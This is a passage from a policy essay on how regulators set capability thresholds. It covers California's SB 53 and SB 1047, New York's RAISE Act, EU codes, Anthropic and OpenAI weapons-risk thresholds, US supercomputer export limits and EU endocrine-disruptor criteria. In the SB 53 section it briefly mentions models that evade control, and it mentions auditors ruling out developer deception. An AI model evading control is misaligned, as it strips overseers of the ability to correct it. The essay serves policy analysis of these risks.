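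The first of SB 53's two layers decides who is covered, using two countable quantities, training compute and revenue. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

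Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to train it further. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. If the company's revenue was $400 million, it must report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts when it releases the model, such as the intended uses. If its revenue then passes $500 million, it must also publish a "frontier AI framework" the following year and comply with it.

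The framework, the second layer, must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets the harm for such a risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The legislature fixed the size of the disaster but left developers to decide how capable a model must be before such a disaster becomes a real possibility, and which tests would show it.

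SB 53 may not even require developers to set a threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company could argue that a general description of its approach is enough.

To keep the first layer up to date, California's Department of Technology must review the three definitions that decide who is covered and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. Only the legislature can make those changes. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power to answer opponents' concerns.

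The committee thought the department might recommend a definition based on capabilities. The statute makes this difficult because it directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the preference for definitions that apply before training favours a definition based on compute. The department also has no role in reviewing the thresholds in companies' frameworks.

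### The bill that California rejected

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state more control over both layers. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that much computing would have cost over $100 million at market prices. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the state's Government Operations Agency was to set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027. If it failed to act, the original threshold would have stayed in force.

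*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the agency could not have changed the dollar figure. This would have weakened its power over the compute figure, because a model had to meet both conditions. When 10¹⁸ operations cost $1, a model reaches 10²⁶ operations and $100 million at the same point. If the price of computing halved, a developer could train a model with almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million. Lowering the compute figure would not have brought that model within the law.

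SB 1047 also let developers choose their safety tests, but unlike SB 53, it held the developers to an outside standard. The bill required them to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Their safety protocols had to be specific enough for a third party to check compliance, and their test records detailed enough for one to repeat the tests. A court could have decided that a company's threshold was too lax.

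Governor Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

The first objection was sound, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same abilities. But it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. SB 53 kept the same compute figure and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The biggest change was that the duties became lighter. A crude threshold does less damage when it leads mainly to disclosure than when it can stop a release, although it misses the same models in both cases. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose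 catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

### New York adopts California's wording

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It originally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and compute costs over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

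On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that replaced most of the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with California's. Under the amended act, a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles its capability thresholds, whereas California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's paperwork is therefore more specific, but the thresholds are still left to developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

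| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Money test | Compute cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Who can change the compute figure | A state agency | The legislature | The legislature |
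| Compulsory outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules. Its rules can add reporting and publication requirements, but the office can only recommend changes to the Act itself.

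### The European code asks for something measurable

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has companies write their own thresholds, but it is stricter about their form. A signatory defines "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the company's model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. The company must also give its framework to the Commission's AI Office.

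Neither California nor New York requires thresholds to be measurable. Signing the code is voluntary, and it provides no cut-offs or tests of its own, so two signatories could define different tiers for the same danger and both comply.

### Help with biological weapons, in two companies' words

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest. Their lower thresholds look alike at first:

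| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| What they can then do | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Potential harm | Catastrophic | Not part of the threshold's wording |

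A model that can guide a science graduate through making a known toxin but is little help in spreading it would probably be above OpenAI's threshold. It might be below Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment and the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline. If it used today's internet instead, each model's contribution would look smaller as newer tools improved. Anthropic's lower threshold has no stated baseline.

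Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a number in its threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the website AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, either ten or all 100,000 would succeed. The same objection applies to Anthropic's phrase "significantly help".

The upper thresholds differ more. A model crosses Anthropic's if a well-funded team that includes recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to design and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. This counts only if the same team, with only the best AI models of 2023, would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological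 threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. Anthropic's weapons thresholds have no separate test for that kind of automation.

The companies also have different rules about evidence. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow the tests with closer study, such as expert probing or laboratory trials, before an internal advisory group assesses the results. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on written analysis and argument, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

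A company may act because it can't rule a capability out. After GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had placed below the critical level for hacking, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Acting on that basis is cautious, but it makes the outcome depend on how much doubt the company will tolerate. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

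Anthropic's best-known safety policy uses its own definition of "catastrophic risk", and the company addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Anthropic might therefore breach the policy without breaching the framework that the state can enforce.

### Quick to update, easy to loosen

The case for letting developers set thresholds is that they know the most about their models. They can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it, and they employ people who understand the results. They can also change a poor test quickly. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the EU does not appear to have used its power to update the AI Act's threshold.

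Speed also lets a company relax a rule that has become inconvenient. Anthropic's public record of its changes contains examples in both directions:

- In October 2024, it disclosed that one round of evaluations had come three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing.
- In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.
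- In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that protection against sophisticated insiders was no longer required.
- In May 2026, it reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

The largest change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The policy kept its thresholds, but Anthropic no longer made the same unconditional promise about models that crossed them.

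In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged that honesty about these limits was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and the second is a particular problem for a law that takes its content from such policies.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed some dangers, including persuasion, from the list the company tracks most closely. The blogger Zvi criticised OpenAI in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

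OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes "measurable" among its new criteria for tracking a risk. This makes sense for a testing programme, since a threshold that nobody can test is of little use. But a serious danger could then get less attention because the science of measuring it is immature, which is usually what legislators are trying to avoid when they act before a test exists.

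### What publication, penalties and audits can fix

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

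Publication lets outsiders notice a change and compare companies, as with the weapons thresholds. It can embarrass a company that sets its thresholds too high. But nobody has to approve the change, and no state official can reject a weak threshold. Companies can also redact material to protect trade secrets or security, and they submit assessments of internally used models to the state in confidence.

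The next safeguard is a penalty for companies that break their own frameworks, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft of the bill. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company's maximum would be at least $15 million.

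The penalty also rewards vague drafting. Suppose one company promises to restrict any model that helps more than 5% of novices complete certain laboratory tasks, and another promises only to weigh all the evidence. If both release a model that helps 8%, prosecutors can show that the first company broke its promise but would struggle to show that the second did, even though it took no less risk. New York's "in detail" requirement may reduce this problem, and its $3 million maximum for later violations is higher than California's, but a detailed framework can still contain a lenient threshold.

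Outside auditors could check what companies do and, with enough authority, whether their thresholds make sense. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare relying on companies' own assessments to letting them grade their own homework. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. It also calls for auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

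California considered a narrower kind of audit in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have required annual audits from 2030. Legislators chose that date to give the auditing industry time to grow. According to the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis, auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. They could have caught a company that ignored its threshold, but not one that set its threshold too high. The final law doesn't require audits. Companies must describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing each model, but a company can meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

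New York's new office may be able to go further without waiting for the legislature, because the Act lets it consider extra publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could require every large developer to publish the tests behind its biological-weapons threshold, the conditions in which it ran them and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. Companies could still choose different thresholds, but outsiders could see which company required the most evidence before acting.

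## Computer export controls and a performance measure that aged

The AI laws described so far have no agreed way to measure capability. American controls on computer exports had an agreed measure for about 15 years, which manufacturers could calculate and officials could check. But computers improved so quickly that the legal limits, and eventually the measure itself, became outdated.

A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear warhead, so exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send very powerful computers to certain countries. From August 1991 to April 2006, the department rated computers by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

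### What the formula counted

An MTOPS rating was a computer's theoretical top speed, which the manufacturer could calculate without running a test. The manufacturer worked out how many operations each processor could in theory complete per second, which depended mainly on its clock speed, and combined the figures for all the processors in the machine. In October 1999, one version of Intel's Pentium III Xeon chip was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, and a computer with eight of them was rated at 8,983, or seven times as much.

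The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that officials wanted such a rating to be a single number that was easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. AI benchmark scores meet these conditions much less well, because they depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that MTOPS indicates a computer's raw speed but not its performance on a given task. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) lists some of what the rating left out, including how long it takes to get data from memory and how fast the connections between components are. A processor that spends half its time waiting for data does half the work its rating suggests. Officials, academics and company representatives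 at a meeting in December 1997 found that computers' actual performance could differ from their ratings by a factor of two.

The formula also counted short, simple operations, which cheap chips perform in large numbers for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting them overstated the chips' capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

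### A number in a statute

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits to 1992, when exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The Commerce Department raised this to 1,500 in 1994, and in January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000.

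Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. After American computers turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military sites, Congress wrote a limit into the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed it on 18 November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

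Section 1211 of the act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department had 24 hours to pass the notice to the other agencies involved. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise, it could ship the computer. A separate section required the Commerce Department to check on each computer after delivery.

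The president could change the 2,000 MTOPS level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

Congress could have known that MTOPS was a poor choice. In November 1995, a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned concluded that advances in computing had made MTOPS a poor benchmark for export controls.

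### Limits that followed Intel's product plans

The table shows the main limits for tier 3 countries, in MTOPS. The machine ratings come mostly from manufacturers' estimates in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) and its 2000 report.

| Announced or in force | Licence level, civilian buyers | Notification level | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 under the 1998 act | Leading single chips were still at about 500 in late 1998 |
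| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | Leading single chips at 1,710 to 2,469 in October |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 | A single chip at about 3,400 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from February 2001 | Fastest single chip at 3,000 to 4,000; eight-chip computers at 26,000 due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Notifications ended in March 2001 | A single chip at 6,100 had been due in late 2000 |
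| January 2002 | 190,000 | None | A single Itanium chip at 6,500; a 32-chip server at 190,000 |

The Commerce Department could raise its licence levels immediately, but any increase in the notification level had to wait for Congress. In 2000, the licence level rose to 28,000 MTOPS at once, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, 2000). By then, President Clinton had announced the next increase. Notifications ended on 20 March, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, so the notification level of 28,000 applied for only 22 days.

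Officials based the new levels on what Intel was about to sell. The level of 12,300 MTOPS matched an eight-chip Pentium computer due in mid-2000, with an expected rating of 12,251. The level of 190,000 matched the 32-chip Itanium server. The president's 1999 report conceded that even computers below the existing limits had significant military uses. It justified the increase by arguing that the machines were too widely available to control.

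GAO could not assess this argument because the administration had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Some of the evidence also counted against it. An industry study forecast sales of fewer than 200,000 eight-processor computers in 2000, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help to add Pentium III chips to them. Japan and Germany, which the report presented as alternative suppliers, also had export controls.

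Later reports to Congress had similar problems. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. When the limit rose to 190,000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis. Auditors could criticise the reports, but the reporting duty didn't make the administration establish how much computing power was dangerous.

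### An Apple desktop crosses the line

When Congress chose a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS in November 1997, it was far above the rating of an ordinary desktop computer. In September 1999, Apple introduced a desktop that exceeded it. GAO listed the computer's Motorola G4 chip at 2,469 MTOPS, and an industry witness put the computer itself at about 2,700.

For about the next four months, a company selling this computer to a university in India had to identify the buyer, notify the Commerce Department and wait up to ten days. Then the notification level rose to 6,500 and the requirement no longer applied. The same computer, which had been 23% above the old level, was 62% below the new one.

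The Apple computer did have some military value. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a Defense Science Board anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the G4's rating. The two machines were not equivalent, since MTOPS left out memory and connections. But computing power useful for designing weapons was now on sale in shops, so there was much less point in withholding it. Although MTOPS was still a rough measure of speed, the 2,000 level no longer picked out computers that the government could realistically keep from other countries.

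The House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000) records an October 1999 dispute over the performance threshold. Dan Hoydysh, speaking for computer manufacturers, said that companies were losing sales and sometimes removing capability from their products to stay below the threshold. Many sold through distributors and could not name the final buyer when they shipped a computer. The 180-day wait was also longer than many products stayed on the market.

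Gary Milhollin, who ran a research project on nuclear arms control, had testified just before Hoydysh that the process was working well. Companies were filing only three or four notifications a day, and officials had stopped sales to India's Nuclear Power Corporation and to a Chinese institute that made rocket parts. A GAO witness said exporters had notified the Commerce Department of 938 proposed sales from February 1998 to March 1999. Agencies cleared 828. They required licence applications for another 101, then approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales.

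Milhollin had good evidence that an imperfect limit could still be useful, because it gave officials a chance to look at the buyer. But this worked only while few computers exceeded the limit. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the original limit, exporters would have had to notify the government about nearly every new office computer they sent to a tier 3 country.

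### Many small computers working as one

A bigger problem was that buyers could get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster, which works on different parts of a calculation at the same time. In 2000, GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence level of 28,000, from parts that were easy to buy. No single machine in the cluster had to exceed the limit. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had such a cluster.

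GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters of linked computers created "a false sense of security". Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, noted that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software users had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. Refusing to sell a finished supercomputer could therefore slow a weapons programme, but it could not prevent the programme from getting the computing power.

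The Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also recommended dropping MTOPS in 2001. The center thought no other single measure would be adequate either, because powerful computers were no longer mainly stand-alone machines. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

The alternatives had problems that are familiar from AI testing. A Commerce Department advisory committee considered Linpack, a standard speed test that computers actually run, but the result depended on the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Some company representatives said that the industry would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers could get around any the government chose. Other experts suggested requiring licences for computers fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful. This limit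 would have risen automatically as computers improved, much as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities rises with the leading models.

In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's requirements.

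### The new formula

In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", after the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, had accepted it. The formula is:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the number of floating-point operations, in trillions, that a processor can perform each second, counting only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the new control level was 0.75.

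The new formula corrected two faults in the old measure. It ignored short operations, which stopped cheap chips from getting credit for work that had little to do with weapons design. Its weights reflected evidence that vector machines achieved more of their theoretical speed on the calculations that mattered to the government. It was also simpler, and exporters could usually apply it using published specifications.

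However, it did not solve the problem of clusters, as two examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide show. Each uses ordinary 2.6 GHz processors that perform two operations per cycle:

- One processor: 0.3 × 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00156
- A Cray XT3 with 1,024 of these processors: 1,024 × 0.00156 = 1.6, which is above the limit
- A cluster with 256 computers of four processors each, connected by an ordinary network: 4 × 0.00156 = 0.006, which is far below it.

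The cluster also has 1,024 processors, but the rules count only its fastest single computer. Exporters had treated clusters the same way under MTOPS. The government knew it was leaving out the combined power of clusters, since it chose 0.75 partly because China already had powerful clusters of ordinary machines. It concentrated on specialised systems that it still thought it could control. Like MTOPS, the new rating left out memory speed.

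Some outdated thresholds remained in the law and regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that a 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in its regulations had been "repeatedly overlooked" during earlier increases. Section 1211 still refers to 2,000 MTOPS in a copy of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office signed in 2024. The reporting procedure also continued after the government stopped measuring computers in MTOPS. The president sent Congress another report under the 1998 act in February 2011, before raising the limit again, according to a later rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

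### How closely this resembles training compute

MTOPS and training compute both count operations as a proxy for ability. A fast computer can't simulate a nuclear explosion well without data from real tests, and a large training run can produce a poor model. Both also become outdated as hardware gets cheaper. The American limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002, roughly doubling every year. The training compute of leading AI models has doubled about every six months, so a compute threshold meant to cover only those models would need even more frequent changes. The European Commission can at least amend its threshold without new legislation.

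One difference is that MTOPS measures a computer's speed, while training compute is a total number of operations. The closest AI equivalent to MTOPS was the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in Biden's 2023 order. It applied to whole computing clusters, which avoided the mistake of counting only one machine. But better training methods now create a similar gap, because they keep some capable models below the training-compute threshold.

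The comparison is weaker for missing tests. In 1997, any manufacturer could calculate a computer's MTOPS rating, though people argued about where to set the limit and how useful the rating was. A developer in 2026 has no equivalent calculation for "high-impact capabilities". The export controls therefore don't show whether legislators should act before a test exists. They do suggest that an agreed AI test would need regular replacement, and that a 180-day wait for each change could make a threshold obsolete before it took effect.

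They also provide little evidence about whether such limits prevent harm. The 1998 study behind the president's reports could not establish which countries were able to use powerful computers for which weapons, because the government had not systematically collected that information. Officials therefore could not tell when raising a limit had become dangerous, although they could see when the limit had become inconvenient for manufacturers.

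## Endocrine disruptors and a missed deadline for scientific criteria

The EU banned endocrine disruptors, a class of chemicals, before its officials had agreed how to identify them. By contrast, when Congress put a computer limit into law in 1997, manufacturers could at least calculate whether a machine exceeded it.

An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that harms the health of people or animals by interfering with their hormones. For example, a substance that blocks thyroid hormone during pregnancy could damage the baby's developing brain.

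### Two bans without a definition

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), regulators may approve a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that acts on the pest, only if they don't consider it an endocrine disruptor that may harm people. They can make an exception if exposure is negligible, meaning people don't come into contact with the substance and residues in food stay below a default limit. A similar rule protects wildlife.

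The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2012) covers biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poisons. Its ban on endocrine disruptors has wider exceptions. Regulators may approve a disruptor if the risk from exposure is negligible, if the substance is essential to combat a serious danger to health or the environment, or if refusing it would harm society disproportionately.

Both bans depend mainly on what a substance can do, and much less on how likely people are to be exposed to a harmful amount. Regulators must refuse a substance once they identify it as an endocrine disruptor, unless an exception applies, so the criteria for identifying one largely determine which substances are refused. Neither regulation contained permanent criteria. The biocides law required the Commission to adopt them in delegated acts by 13 December 2013. The pesticides law required it only to present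 a draft to a committee of national officials by 14 December 2013.

### What the interim criteria caught and missed

Until the Commission acted, both laws applied the same interim criteria. These borrowed from the EU's general system for classifying chemicals, which had classes for substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction but none for endocrine disruptors. Category 2 in each class is for suspected harm, where the evidence is weaker than in categories 1A and 1B. There were two rules:

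- A substance in category 2 for both cancer and reproductive harm counted as an endocrine disruptor.
- A substance in category 2 for reproductive harm that was also toxic to the endocrine organs, such as the thyroid gland, "may" count as one.

Suppose a fungicide causes tumours by injuring the liver and harms embryos by slowing cell division. Neither effect involves hormones, but if the fungicide is in category 2 for both, it counts as an endocrine disruptor under the first rule. Now suppose an insecticide stops thyroid hormone from reaching the brains of unborn animals but doesn't cause cancer or damage any gland. It is an endocrine disruptor in the ordinary sense, but neither rule covers it.

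Something like the second case did happen. In an early overview of its pesticide assessments, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported concerns about the endocrine effects of 15 substances and no specific concerns about 24 others. Some substances did not meet the interim criteria even though the companies' own studies contained worrying evidence. EFSA cautioned that it had assessed too few substances for a statistical analysis.

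The Commission later screened substances under four possible sets of criteria, and according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Final report*, keeping the interim criteria was the most conservative option. The interim criteria could therefore lead to bans on more substances than a proper definition would, and still miss some endocrine disruptors. The pesticides law had no interim criteria for wildlife, and officials had to rely on general test guidelines.

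### Why the Commission missed the deadline

The Commission's environment department spent almost two years on the criteria and had a nearly final draft in 2013. According to *Court decision on endocrine disrupters*, an account by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, scientists close to industry then sent a letter of protest and asked for an impact assessment. In July 2013, Catherine Day, the Commission's most senior civil servant, told its departments to carry one out before adopting any criteria.

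The scientists disagreed about whether endocrine disruptors have safe levels. Toxicologists usually look for a dose that causes no visible harm in animals and set the limit for people well below it. The pesticides law requires a safety margin of at least 100. Some endocrinologists doubted that this method worked for chemicals that disrupt hormones, because the body responds to tiny amounts of hormones and a small dose at a sensitive stage of pregnancy might do lasting damage. Other scientists thought endocrine disruptors had safe levels, like most other poisons.

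This led to a dispute over potency. If one chemical disrupts hormones at half a milligram per kilogram of body weight and another does so only at 500, criteria with a potency cut-off could exempt the second. Supporters of a cut-off would say that nobody is likely to swallow that much. Opponents would reply that people are exposed to many weak disruptors at once, and that tests might miss effects at low doses.

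In June 2014, the Commission published four options: keep the interim criteria, adopt the World Health Organization's (WHO) definition, add categories for different strengths of evidence, or add potency. Because substances identified as endocrine disruptors were usually banned, the choice would decide which products left the market. This gave companies good reason to lobby over what looked like a technical definition.

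The complexity of the problem only partly explains the missed deadline. *Setting the right criteria to identify endocrine disruptors*, by Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, attributes the delay to that complexity. A European Parliament research briefing from April 2016, *Setting criteria on endocrine disruptors*, also found no consensus among scientists or regulators. But the WHO's definition dated from 2002, and EFSA endorsed it in February 2013, more than nine months before the deadline. The Commission could have adopted it on time and argued about potency afterwards, though it would have had to accept that some weak disruptors would be banned in the meantime.

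### Sweden takes the Commission to court

Sweden complained in October 2013 that the Commission had not proposed a draft act, although it had already made draft criteria public. The Commission replied four months later that it would conduct an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden then made a formal request for action, which the law requires before a lawsuit of this kind. The Commission answered in May 2014 that the work was still under way.

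Sweden sued on 4 July 2014 under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU's courts declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The case concerned only the biocides law, which had the stricter deadline. France, Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland supported Sweden, as did Parliament and the Council, which had set the deadline.

The Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by its legal service, sets out the Commission's arguments and the court's answers:

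| The Commission's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The date was a target and did not bind the Commission | The duty was "clear, precise and unconditional", and the legislators had never changed the date |
| Critics had called the draft criteria unscientific and feared for the internal market | Criticism did not remove the duty, and the legislators had already balanced health against trade |
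| The Commission first had to assess the impact of each option | The law did not require an impact assessment, and carrying one out would not have excused the delay |
| The pesticides law and an EU environment programme affected the duty | The Commission had to keep the two laws consistent itself, and the programme was not binding |

The court ruled for Sweden on 16 December 2015, two years and three days after the deadline. The General Court of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), adds that the Commission had never proposed postponing the date. Proposing a postponement was the lawful way to get more time, and the Commission did so ten years later for the high-risk AI rules.

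The reasoning is hard on a body that has to settle a scientific dispute by a fixed date, but I don't think it is unfair. The legislators knew the science was unsettled, which is why they supplied interim criteria.

 

The deadline also gave Sweden its case against the Commission. The Commission's similar duty under Article 51(3) of the AI Act has no deadline, so a government trying to force it to adopt capability benchmarks would have a much weaker claim.

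### What the judgment changed

The court could declare that the Commission had broken the law, but it could not write the criteria itself. It set no new deadline and imposed no fine. Article 266 of the treaty then required the Commission to take the "necessary measures" to comply, and the Commission finished its impact assessment before setting the criteria.

In June 2016, Parliament condemned the Commission for still not complying. Its resolution noted that, according to the court, the criteria had to be based on scientific data about the endocrine system, independently of economic considerations. The Commission replied in its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution on endocrine disruptors* (2016) that its decision was based on science. It had presented drafts for both laws on 15 June, six months after the judgment.

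The judgment may have saved some time, because Greens/EFA had understood that the Commission planned to reach its first conclusions only at the end of 2016. But the Commission was still in breach after presenting a draft. In *Disrupted Criteria* (2017), the environmental law organisation ClientEarth counted four versions of the criteria by February 2017, none of them adopted. Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, suggested that the court might need to intervene again.

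The Commission adopted the biocide criteria on 4 September 2017, according to EU Monitor's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100* (2017). They applied from 7 June 2018, almost four and a half years after the deadline and two and a half years after the judgment.

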